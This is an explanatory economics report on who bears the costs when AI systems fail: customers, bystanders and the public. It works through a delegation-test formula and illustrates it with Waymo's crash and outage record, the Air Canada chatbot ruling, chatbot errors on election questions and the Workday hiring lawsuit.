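# Which costs of AI failures fall on others: customers, bystanders and systems that share a model

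## Why some costs of an AI failure never reach the firm that chose the AI

When a firm gives a task to an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the firm keeps the savings and risks the system getting the task wrong. The firm bears part of any loss through refunds, damages, fines, higher insurance premiums and lost business, and other people bear the rest. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an externality, and they have studied externalities from factory smoke, road traffic and accidents for about a century. The same analysis applies to harm from AI systems, although the people who may bear the losses are less familiar.

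The delegator is the firm that hands a task to an AI system. The developer is the company that builds and supplies the AI model, and it may supply many delegators at once. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes AI agents as systems that take a general instruction, form a complex plan and carry it out with little direct oversight, entering into transactions along the way. For example, a haulage firm that delegates dispatching lets the system assign loads, drivers and lorries itself, instead of having it suggest routes to a dispatcher who decides, so a mistake can reach the road before anyone has looked at it.

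A reliability failure occurs when an AI system does its task wrongly, or not at all, without anyone intending harm, which excludes fraud and hacking. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists medical misdiagnoses, mistakes in legal briefs and financial losses among the harms that such failures have already caused. According to the report, agents are riskier than systems that only produce text for a person to review, because agents act directly on other systems or on the physical world and people have fewer chances to step in.

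### Pigou and Coase on costs that fall on others

In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, distinguished an investment's private net product, which is what the investor gets from it, from its social net product, which is what everybody gets from it. The two differ when someone serving a paying customer incidentally harms a third person who cannot enforce compensation. Pigou's examples include a landowner who preserves game and whose rabbits overrun a neighbour's land, and cars that wear out public roads. The investor does not pay for the harm, so the private return exceeds the social one and too much money goes into the activity. Changing the contract between the investor and the customer does not help, because the injured person is not part of it. Pigou therefore proposed that the state tax harmful activities and subsidise helpful ones. Making the decider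 bear such a cost is now called internalising it.

Some losses to other people are not a net cost to society. Pigou called it a fallacy to count rivals' losses on obsolete equipment as a cost of the better production method that replaced it, because buyers gain through lower prices what the rivals lose. Likewise, a haulier that loses trade to a cheaper competitor that runs on AI may have a grievance, but buyers' savings offset its loss.

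Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that harm is reciprocal. Protecting the victim hurts the person who would otherwise have gone ahead, so Coase thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. In the best-known illustration, a cattle-raiser's herd strays onto a farmer's crops, and adding a third steer destroys another $3 worth of crops a year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, he pays $3 in damages for the third steer. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep the herd at two, and he gives up that $3 by adding the steer. The third steer costs him $3 either way, so the herd ends up the same size and the legal rule affects only who is richer.

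That result holds only where bargaining costs nothing, an assumption Coase called very unrealistic. Finding the people concerned, negotiating with them, drawing up a contract and checking that everyone keeps to it are often expensive enough to prevent the bargain. This is the part of Coase's argument that is useful for AI failures, because it separates two groups of victims. Customers deal with the delegator and could in principle bargain, complain or leave, while bystanders have no contract with it. For example, a shop that depends on a haulier's deliveries can negotiate a penalty for late ones, but a motorist who will one day meet a badly scheduled lorry cannot negotiate anything, because neither side knows in advance who the motorist will be.

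### The delegation test

Four quantities are enough to compare the firm's decision with society's:

- *g* is the yearly saving from delegating the task.
- *p* is the extra probability of a failure in a year, over and above the probability with human staff.
- *L* is the total loss if the failure happens, whoever bears it.
- *s* is the internalised share, the fraction of *L* that the delegator ends up bearing by any route.

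Delegation adds an expected loss of *p* × *L* a year. The firm expects to bear *s* × *p* × *L* of it, so a firm that follows its own interest delegates when

*g* > *s* × *p* × *L*

whereas society as a whole gains only when

*g* > *p* × *L*.

The two conditions are the same if *s* is 100%. If *s* is lower, there is a gap between them, and any delegation whose saving falls in that gap benefits the firm but produces a net loss for the firm and everyone else combined.

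In an invented example, a haulage firm can save $80,000 a year by letting an AI system do its dispatching. The system is 1 percentage point a year more likely than human dispatchers to cause a serious failure, which would cost $10m in total. This adds an expected loss of $100,000 a year. The firm would bear 60% of that, or $60,000, so it delegates and comes out $20,000 a year ahead. Other people bear the remaining $40,000, which leaves society as a whole $20,000 a year worse off.

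The firm in this example may know all four figures exactly and still delegate. In practice its estimates will probably be poor, because an extra risk of 1% a year means one extra failure in a century on average. Most firms that delegate at that risk would see years of savings and no failure.

If the saving were $50,000, the haulier in this example would keep its human dispatchers without any outside pressure, because its own share of the expected loss is larger than that. If the saving were $120,000, it would delegate and society would gain $20,000, although other people would still bear $40,000 of expected loss. Those people might have a strong claim to compensation, but stopping the delegation would be a mistake. An escaped cost is therefore necessary for too much delegation, but not sufficient. At a saving of $80,000, the haulier stops delegating once its share of the expected loss, *s*,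 passes 80%, so it does not have to bear the whole loss for its decision to change.

The sign of *p* matters too, because a firm with a low internalised share is too slow to adopt safe systems as well as too willing to adopt risky ones. Suppose the AI system were safer than human dispatchers by the same 1 percentage point, and cost $80,000 a year more to run. The firm would count only $60,000 of the $100,000 in avoided losses and would refuse to buy it, so society would forgo a gain of $20,000. Pigou described similar cases, such as a lamp at a private door that also lights the street.

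*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models the private half of the test. In its model, a firm replaces a person with AI when the AI costs less after an adjustment for reliability, compliance and reputational risk. These are all risks to the firm, so its comparison leaves out losses to others that bring it no penalty or bad press. *s* measures these omitted losses.

The formula makes several simplifications. It treats an expected loss of $100,000 as equivalent to a certain one, which is more reasonable for a large company than for a family injured by a lorry. It counts all of *g* as a gain to society, which is fair only if the dispatchers whose wages the firm saves find other useful work. It also treats the firm as a single decision-maker. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) drops that assumption and lets a worker choose between doing a task and passing it to an AI.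 Doing the task takes personal effort, so some workers delegate even where the organisation would prefer that they did not. This distortion does not depend on how the losses from errors are shared, so it can increase delegation even in a firm that pays for every failure in full.

### How carefully the firm delegates

The internalised share affects both whether a firm delegates and how it does so. The point is an old one in the economics of accident law. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared legal rules by the benefits people get from their activities minus the total losses, assuming that everyone is risk-neutral. According to Shavell, drivers who must pay for any losses they cause pedestrians take due care, and they make a trip only when it is worth more to them than the payments they can expect.

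Suppose the haulier in the example could pay a person $50,000 a year to review the AI's schedules, and the review would remove three quarters of the extra risk. Expected losses would fall from $100,000 to $25,000 a year. Compared with human dispatching, delegation would then leave society $5,000 a year better off instead of $20,000 worse off. But the firm's own share of the expected loss would fall by only $45,000, which is less than the review costs, so its yearly gain from delegating would drop from $20,000 to $15,000. It therefore delegates and skips the review. If it bore the whole loss, it would delegate and pay for the reviewer.

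Under a rule of thumb that Judge Learned Hand put as a formula, American judges find a defendant at fault if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies this rule to AI and counts filters, limits on what an agent may do and human oversight as precautions. On the illustrative figures, the haulier clearly fails Hand's test because it declined to spend $50,000 to prevent $75,000 of expected loss, but a court might never see those figures.

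*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds the same incentive into a model of the whole economy. The risk that firms create grows with the number of agents they deploy, the share of the agents' output that nobody can verify, and how far the agents depart from what people intend. Each firm pays for this risk at a rate called the priced liability wedge, which rises with insurance requirements, legal enforcement, disclosure duties and damage to reputation. Firms spend more on checking as the rate rises. As it approaches zero, their spending falls towards the lowest feasible level, but they continue to deploy agents. The wedge plays the same role as *s*, although it is a price per unit of risk and *s* is a fraction of a loss. Catalini and colleagues call the result the central market failure of an economy of agents. This conclusion comes from a model, and the severity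 of the failure in a given trade depends on the internalised share there.

### Harmony games and social dilemmas

Firms that compete with one another by delegating to AI may also be harming themselves. In a harmony game, each player's best choice is also best for the group. In a social dilemma, all the players end up worse off when each makes its own best choice than if they had held back.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes two self-driving cars on the same road as close to a harmony game, since a collision would harm both far more than either could gain by risky overtaking. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models the opposite case, in which each person's use of AI raises the standard for everyone else. Everyone would prefer less AI use, but each person still has a reason to use more. A dilemma can also produce too little delegation. In the negotiation experiment in *Choose Your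 Agent* (2026), people who did not use an available AI delegate earned a higher average surplus (0.218) than those who did (0.201), and the group as a whole missed out on an outcome that wider use would have brought.

The delegation test does not show which of these situations competing firms are in. The hypothetical haulier gains $20,000 while outsiders lose $40,000. If ten such hauliers delegate and all the escaped costs fall on customers and bystanders, all ten are better off and face no dilemma among themselves. They would have good reason to lobby against a rule that held everyone back, though an industry in a real dilemma might welcome one.

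### Three ways for a cost to escape

The simplest case is a single failure that harms outsiders. For example, one haulier's AI system makes one bad decision, and the people harmed cannot recover all their losses. The test applies directly, and most of the work is finding *L* and *s*.

A different problem arises when many systems fail at once. Ten hauliers may depend on one supplier whose service stops, which is concentration risk, or they may run separate systems that make the same wrong decision because their developers trained or built them alike, which is correlation risk. Hadfield and Koh point out that copies of the same agent, within a firm and across firms, make correlated mistakes that do not cancel out. A joint failure may cost more than ten separate ones, since customers whose haulier fails can no longer turn to another. No single firm has much reason to consider that extra cost.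 In *Cognitive Debt*, each user takes the risk in the whole system as given and ignores their own small contribution to it, and a haulier choosing the same model as its nine competitors is in the same position. Bengio and colleagues accept that agents built on one base model may fail together, but found little empirical evidence of it in deployed systems.

A cascade is a failure that spreads because others react to it, so the systems involved need not share a model or a supplier. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) extend the usual calculation of probability times loss to account for this. They multiply the probability of failure by the value exposed, by the scope of what the system may change without a human, and by propagation, the number of further steps the error passes through before somebody catches it. They offer the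 formula as a way of thinking and have not calibrated it, but it shows why a firm that looks only at its own operations can badly misjudge *L*. Hadfield and Koh cite the flash crash of 2010, in which US share prices collapsed within minutes, alongside their point about copied agents. The mechanism they report, automated traders that could not absorb a large wave of selling, looks more like a cascade than like one error in many copies.

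The first step in working out which costs of a particular delegation fall outside the firm is to list who is hurt and make a fair comparison with the human alternative. For the haulier, this means splitting the $10m. The next step is to estimate the internalised share from what customers recover, what bystanders can claim, and what suppliers and insurers take over. Joint failures and cascades need separate estimates, because a sum over single firms leaves them out. It is possible to tell whether the competing firms face a social dilemma only after establishing where the costs fall. The remedy has to be chosen last, since a rule that makes one haulier pay for its own accidents may do nothing about ten hauliers that stop on the same morning.

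## Listing who is hurt, and choosing what to compare with

An account of an AI failure has to include everyone the failure makes worse or better off, whether or not they deal with the firm using the AI. For a haulage firm that lets an AI system do its dispatching, the list has eight entries.

| Party | What a failure can cost them | What to check before adding it up |
|---|---|---|
| Delegator | Wrecked lorries, staff time, lost trade | Society does not lose the trade that moves to a rival |
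| Its workers | Injury, stress, dismissal | Overtime pay is already in the firm's costs |
| Customers | Spoiled goods, halted production | A refund moves the loss to the delegator |
| Bystanders | Injury, damaged property, delay | Many never find out what caused the harm |
| Rivals | Delays on the same roads, stricter rules for the whole trade | They may also gain sales |
| Developer | Repairs to the system, refunds, lost reputation | Its contract may leave most losses with the delegator |
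| Insurers | Claims | A payment replaces a loss that is already on the list |
| Public purse | Police, fire crews, hospitals, road repairs | Fines bring money in |

### Real losses and transfers

A real loss destroys something or uses it up, as when a load spoils, someone breaks a leg or a driver spends an hour in a traffic jam. A transfer moves money from one person to another without changing the total. Refunds, damages, fines and insurance payments are transfers. They help determine the internalised share, *s*, but do not belong in the total loss, *L*.

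Rivals' extra sales are partly a transfer and partly a real cost. Suppose the customers of a stranded haulier pay a competitor $100,000 for emergency deliveries, and the competitor spends $80,000 on wages, fuel and wear to make them. The $80,000 is a real cost, because those drivers and lorries could have been doing something else. Only the $20,000 profit is a transfer from the customers to the competitor. Subtracting the full $100,000 from the damage would treat the deliveries as if they had cost nothing to make.

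Insurance can lead to the opposite error, counting the same loss twice. If a lorry destroys $500,000 of a shop's stock and the insurer pays for all of it, the loss is still $500,000, but the insurer now bears it. Adding the payment to the value of the stock would wrongly give a loss of $1 million. The only extra real cost is the work of handling the claim.

Official figures on road crashes show both the total cost and who pays it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, put the economic cost of the country's crashes in 2019 at $340bn. According to NHTSA's *Traffic Crashes Cost America $340 Billion in 2019*, private insurers pay about 54% of such costs, crash victims about 23%, and third parties about 14%. These are shares of a single total, so the insurers' payments are already included in it. The third parties include uninvolved motorists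 delayed in traffic behind a crash. Leaving third parties out of the account would omit nearly $48bn.

### The human baseline

People make mistakes too, so the delegation test counts only the extra probability of failure. Suppose the invented haulier's probability of failure rises by 1 percentage point, from 2% a year with human dispatchers to 3% with the AI system. Someone who ignored the baseline would attribute an expected loss of $300,000 a year to the AI system instead of $100,000, and would wrongly reject the delegation that saves $120,000.

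The test also assumes that an AI failure costs as much as a human one. If it does not, the comparison needs a separate probability and loss for each:

extra expected loss = (*p* of AI × *L* of AI) − (*p* of human × *L* of human)

For example, an AI system might fail half as often as the human dispatchers, at 1% a year, but do $30m of damage each time. Its expected annual loss would then be $300,000, which is 50% more than the dispatchers' $200,000.

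The right baseline depends on the decision. A haulier that plans its routes with conventional software should compare the AI system with that software and the staff who run it. If the haulier has already handed route planning to the AI system and is deciding whether to pay for a human reviewer, it should compare the system with and without the reviewer. Whatever the baseline, harm that outsiders avoid counts as a benefit.

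### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis offer the best evidence for such a comparison, because crashes are fairly easy to count and human drivers have a long crash record. Waymo develops the driving system and runs the taxis, so it is both developer and delegator.

By Waymo's own analysis, its cars drove 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 and had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 841 fewer in total. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% lower. People outside the cars also benefited, with 87 fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 56 fewer that injured cyclists.

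Waymo counted its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the federal regulator. For human drivers, it used crashes recorded by police in the same areas, gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raised the result because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. That last correction favours Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%.

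A company's study of its own safety needs an outside check, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has done one. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, keeping only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, very close to the company's figure. They had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes overall, but the result varied by city. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, while Austin's rate was 4% higher on a small sample. The injury result has held up as mileage has grown, with an earlier study, cited in a comparison of driverless and human crashes called *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), finding an 80% reduction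 over 7.1 million miles.

The weakest part of the comparison is the choice of human drivers. Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in the area, including drunk drivers and people in old cars, but a robotaxi mostly replaces a taxi or ride-hailing driver. Waymo says no suitable public data exist for those drivers. It does cite a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the gap. It is still unknown whether professional drivers would do much better than average.

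### What a crash rate leaves out

Waymo's analysis covers only surface streets because its cars have driven few miles on freeways. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles setting up a blockade on Interstate 280. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the Highway 101 incident to 5 November. Waymo had already paused freeway driving in several cities in May to improve how its cars handle construction zones, and the DMV said the new incident happened despite earlier corrective measures.

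The company pointed out that there were no injuries or collisions. The incidents don't add to a count of crashes, but they are evidence about *p* because they put road workers in danger. People also drive into roadworks by mistake, so a fair account would need the human rate per freeway mile as a baseline.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed a different gap in the crash figures. A fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes first ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities regulator that the cars coped for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to arrive much faster than usual, answers slowed, and some cars sat at junctions waiting for them. The company suspended the service at about 5:55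 pm.

The filing lists 829 vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some accounts describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which confuses stops with cars. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

Several groups on the list of affected parties were hurt:

- Emergency services and the people waiting for them. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire itself.
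- The public purse. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold to the company's hotline, and that first responders had to move two of the cars by hand. City officials complained of becoming "default roadside assistance".
- Other road users. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, describes video of fire engines and city buses stuck behind the cars.

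Hardly any of this would show up in a crash rate, because a stationary car enters the figures only if something hits it.

Waymo is responsible only for the delay its cars added that evening. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut, and a city full of human drivers would have had jams too. But human drivers would not have waited for a remote worker's permission, as Waymo's cars did. Newsday reported that a resident found five Waymos crowding the junction outside his home and left in an Uber, whose driver had to swerve between them. The added delay is hard to estimate because Waymo's representatives declined, at a hearing in March 2026, to tell the city how long the company's disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

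The cars failed jointly. By the company's figures at that hearing, 70 remote operators served about 3,000 vehicles across the country. One car that stops to request help does little harm, but when hundreds do so at once, their requests form a queue and delay one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could mean moving particular cars first. A system that treats every car as independent has difficulty doing that.

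The problem is not limited to Waymo or to power cuts. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped at the same time in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026).

An average can therefore improve while joint failures get worse. Suppose ten hauliers with human dispatchers each lose two working days a year to mistakes, and no two firms lose the same day. With AI systems, each loses only one day, but all ten lose the same day. The total falls from 20 lost days to 10, but customers who could always turn to nine other firms now have one day a year when no haulier is available.

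For Waymo, the balance still looks clearly favourable on surface streets, since one evening of blocked junctions would have to do extraordinary harm to outweigh 841 avoided injury crashes. But that comparison only helps decide whether to have robotaxis at all. Waymo has since made it possible to notify the whole fleet of a power cut, so that cars don't need to request help at each dark signal. That precaution should be judged against the same fleet without it, and a good crash record would not have justified leaving it out.

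### The haulier's $10m

The invented haulier's loss can now be split up. Suppose its AI system draws up a schedule that leaves a driver too little rest, and the lorry crashes on a busy road and sets off a pile-up. The driver escapes unhurt. The real losses, with all transfers removed, are:

- $3m for the haulier, in wrecked vehicles, clearing up and disruption at its depot
- $4m for its customers, in destroyed goods and factories that stand idle for want of parts
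- $3m for bystanders, in injuries, damaged cars and hours of delay, including the emergency services' costs

If the customers' insurers pay $2m of the $4m, the total loss is still $10m. The haulier bears 30% of it before anyone recovers anything from the haulier. To reach the 60% internalised share in the earlier example, the haulier would have to bear another $3m of other people's losses through refunds, damages and similar routes.

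The bystanders' $3m is the figure most likely to be too low, because some victims never learn that they were victims. Neither a motorist who loses an hour in the jam nor a patient whose ambulance arrives late knows that a dispatching system caused the delay, so adding up complaints and legal claims will miss both. A better method is to estimate how many people the event delayed and for how long. If the pile-up delayed 20,000 people by an hour each, and an hour were worth $20 to them, the delay alone would cost them $400,000, and probably none of them would file a claim.

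Relying on recorded incidents can also distort the comparison with human staff, in either direction. The haulier's files will contain the crash but perhaps not the late loads that customers didn't complain about, so the AI system looks better than it is. It can also look worse than a human dispatcher, because software usually logs its errors, while a dispatcher often fixes a mistake by phone without recording it. Road crash data have the same problem. IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes go unreported, whereas robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage until the rules changed in 2025. The haulier can avoid most of this distortion by choosing an outcome that it can measure in the same way for both, such as deliveries that arrive more than a day late, and checking it against customers' records.

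## Losses to customers and how much of them the firm pays back

A customer's loss can return to the firm if the firm gives a refund, if the customer claims under the contract or consumer law, or if the customer takes future business elsewhere. Each route depends on several steps in turn, and if one fails, the customer is left with the loss.

| Route | What it needs | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
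| Refund | The customer notices the failure and asks for the money | Small sums; losses much larger than the price paid |
| Contract claim | Proof that the firm broke a definite promise, and a claim worth more than it costs to bring | Liability caps, arbitration clauses, vague promises |
| Consumer law | A private customer, and a cheap tribunal or an active regulator | Customers who don't know their rights; business customers, who have fewer |
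| Leaving | The customer blames the right firm and has somewhere else to go | One-off purchases; quality that customers cannot judge |

### A claim that succeeded

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline did not accept applications after travel, as stated on another page of its website. Moffatt bought two flights at the full fare, applied within a week, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but did not refund the difference.

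Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for the chatbot's answers because the chatbot was part of its website, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. It also found that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

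The airline paid back close to 100% of this one loss, not counting Moffatt's time. But the circumstances were unusually good for a claim. Moffatt learned of the mistake when the airline refused the refund, had kept a screenshot, and could use a tribunal that charged only C$125 and did not require a lawyer. Even so, the money took 15 months to arrive. If only one in ten passengers with the same loss had persisted that long, the airline would have paid back 10% of their total losses.

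The ruling also leaves open a possible defence based on contract terms. Air Canada tried this defence, but it failed because the airline never gave the tribunal a copy of the terms. If a firm produced a clear term disclaiming its chatbot's answers, a tribunal would at least have to decide whether the term was valid.

### Caps, arbitration and small sums

Rogerson (1981) gives two reasons why a contract may protect a customer less than it appears to. A lawsuit can cost more than the customer would recover, and writing a contract that describes the expected conduct precisely enough for a court to enforce is expensive. A shop that loses $2,000 because of a late delivery will not spend $5,000 on a lawsuit. If its contract promises only "reasonable care", the two sides can argue about how closely a person should have checked the AI system's schedules.

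Firms can also limit in advance what they owe. A liability cap sets the most a firm will pay, and a separate clause often excludes indirect losses, such as the cost of an idle factory. If a haulier caps its liability at $100,000 a load, it pays for a $60,000 loss in full but for only a quarter of a $400,000 loss. Once the damage exceeds the cap, the contract gives the haulier no further reason to limit it. Developers often put similar caps in their contracts with delegators.

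A cap on the haulier's liability can still be fair. The customer usually knows better than the haulier what a late load would cost, and may be able to hold spare stock cheaply. If the customer gets a lower rate in return for accepting the cap, the haulier has in effect paid for the expected losses in advance. But the lower rate encourages care only if customers can tell a careful haulier from a careless one. Otherwise rates reflect the average risk in the trade, and a haulier that stops checking its AI system's schedules keeps all the money it saves.

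Consumer law in many countries makes unfair terms unenforceable against private customers, and some regulators can seek refunds for everyone affected. Business customers get much less of this protection because lawmakers expect them to look after themselves.

An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and in the United States it often prevents customers from suing as a group. This matters most for small losses. Few lawyers would take on a $50 claim, but ten thousand of them together are worth $500,000. Courts do not always enforce these clauses. A federal judge refused to send a lawsuit by subscribers to the chatbot Grok to arbitration because the notice of the terms on its sign-up page was not conspicuous enough, according to a summary alongside Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The dispute was about automatic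 renewals, not wrong answers, and a clearer sign-up page might have changed the result.

### When losing customers is enough

A firm may take care even without the threat of a lawsuit, because careless work loses it future sales. Klein and Leffler (1981) showed in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that a firm keeps its promises if the present value of the profit it would lose on future sales is greater than what it would gain by breaking them now.

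The firm must therefore have something to lose when customers leave. It loses nothing if competition has driven its price down to the costs it would save by leaving the market. Klein and Leffler concluded that reliable firms will generally charge more than the perfectly competitive price, and that the extra pays for their reliability. Their theory also explains why firms spend heavily on advertising and other assets that are useful only to themselves. Such spending is a sign that the firm intends to perform well, because the assets lose their value if customers leave.

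Liability caps and small claims don't necessarily leave customers unprotected, because a firm's reputation gives it a reason to serve them well even without a court or a contract that defines good service. An annoyed shopkeeper can switch hauliers even if the complaint would not win a case. A haulier with a good name also has more to lose from a bad AI system than a newcomer does.

The weak point is the chance that customers find out. A firm relying on reputation alone keeps taking care when

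*d* × *V* > *c*

where *d* is the yearly chance that customers discover the carelessness and leave, *V* is the present value of the business they would take with them, and *c* is the yearly saving from cutting care.

Suppose the invented haulier earns $100,000 a year more from its customers than it could earn by using its lorries another way. At a discount rate of 10%, that extra income is worth $1m today. Dropping the person who reviews the AI system's schedules would save $50,000 a year.

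| Chance that customers find out and leave (*d*) | Expected loss of business (*d* × *V*) | What the haulier does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1m | Keeps the reviewer |
| 20% | $200,000 | Keeps the reviewer |
| 4% | $40,000 | Drops the reviewer |
| 1% | $10,000 | Drops the reviewer |

The haulier switches at a 5% chance of customers leaving. The chance can easily be lower than that, because customers leave only if something goes wrong, they notice, they blame the haulier, and another firm can take their loads. If the chances of these four steps are 50%, 50%, 40% and 40%, the overall chance is 4%, even though no single step is very unlikely.

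Reputation gives a firm even less reason to prevent rare disasters. In the earlier example, the reviewer lowered the yearly chance of a serious failure by 0.75 percentage points. If customers learn about the missing reviewer only from such a failure, dropping the reviewer costs the haulier an expected $7,500 a year in lost business, even if every customer notices the crash and leaves. The customers' business would have to be worth about $6.7m for reputation alone to justify keeping the reviewer. Reputation is a stronger incentive if the same carelessness also causes small mistakes every week, because customers then see late loads before there is a crash.

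### Advice that users cannot check

In a review of how people enforce incomplete contracts, MacLeod found that the efficiency of repeat purchase depends heavily on the good or service. Customers can see whether a parcel has arrived, but they cannot judge the quality of some kinds of advice even afterwards. Economists call such services credence goods, and AI systems' answers are often credence goods too.

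Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that researchers tested seven AI services before the US midterm elections of November 2026, using questions that people commonly type into Google. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote stated a fact that was wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The error rate on voting questions was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

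The figures for individual services are open to some dispute. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026), Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit behind the test says it got comparable results on the web interface.

A misled voter who goes to vote on the wrong day discovers the mistake at the polling place, but one who is wrongly told that the registration deadline has passed may stay home and never find out. Even a voter who discovers the error has lost something without a market price, so the firm has little to refund.

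Users would also struggle to choose a better service from their own experience, because a person who asks a single question can't tell an error rate of one in three from one in ten. Published tests can reveal some of these differences. Microsoft told NPR that it had since improved Copilot's election answers, which suggests that concern for its reputation gives a firm some reason to fix errors once an outsider has measured them. That pressure probably depends on somebody continuing to pay for the tests.

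### Job applicants and insured patients

Many people who deal with a delegator are not its customers. A job applicant cannot bargain over how an employer screens applications, and can avoid the screening only by giving up the chance at the job. A wrong rejection does the employer little harm if another good candidate is available, so the employer may never have reason to look for the error.

The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether people can recover some of that loss under American discrimination law. Workday supplies recruitment software to employers, so it is the developer and the employers are the delegators. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that he had applied to more than 100 jobs at companies using its tools and failed every time. In an early ruling in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District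 Court for the Northern District of California held that Workday could plausibly count as an employer under federal discrimination law because employers had allegedly delegated part of the hiring decision to its software, as the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains.

Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate. The remaining case rests mainly on disparate impact, the legal theory that an apparently neutral practice can unlawfully harm a protected group even if nobody intends it. A screening tool with that kind of unintended bias would be a reliability failure.

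The case has lasted nearly four years, and the court has not yet decided whether the software discriminates. In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which more than 15,000 people have since joined. In 2026 Lin ruled that federal age-discrimination law covers applicants. In June, according to HR Dive, Lin also allowed people who live outside California to bring claims under that state's law. In September the plaintiffs asked to bring their claims as a class action. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. A hearing on both motions will take place on 9 March 2027.

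Much of the dispute is about whether applicants can trace their loss to the software. The plaintiffs say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's system in 2024 and received about 27 million job offers, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). On those figures, more than nine in ten applications did not lead to an offer, so an applicant can learn almost nothing about the software from a rejection. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people in the collective. According to its filings, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained do not record it.

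Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. A comparison of rejection rates would be stronger evidence, because when most applications fail anyway, individual accounts will look much the same whether or not the software is somewhat biased.

The dispute over group claims could determine how much money applicants recover. Workday says that it "made none of the decisions they challenge" and that a court would have to examine the employers' decisions job by job. If Lin agrees, many applicants will have a claim that costs more to prove than it is worth. They also have less help from the government than at first. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, supported Mobley early in the case. But Bloomberg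 Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that an executive order of April 2025 directed the agency to stop using disparate impact in enforcement.

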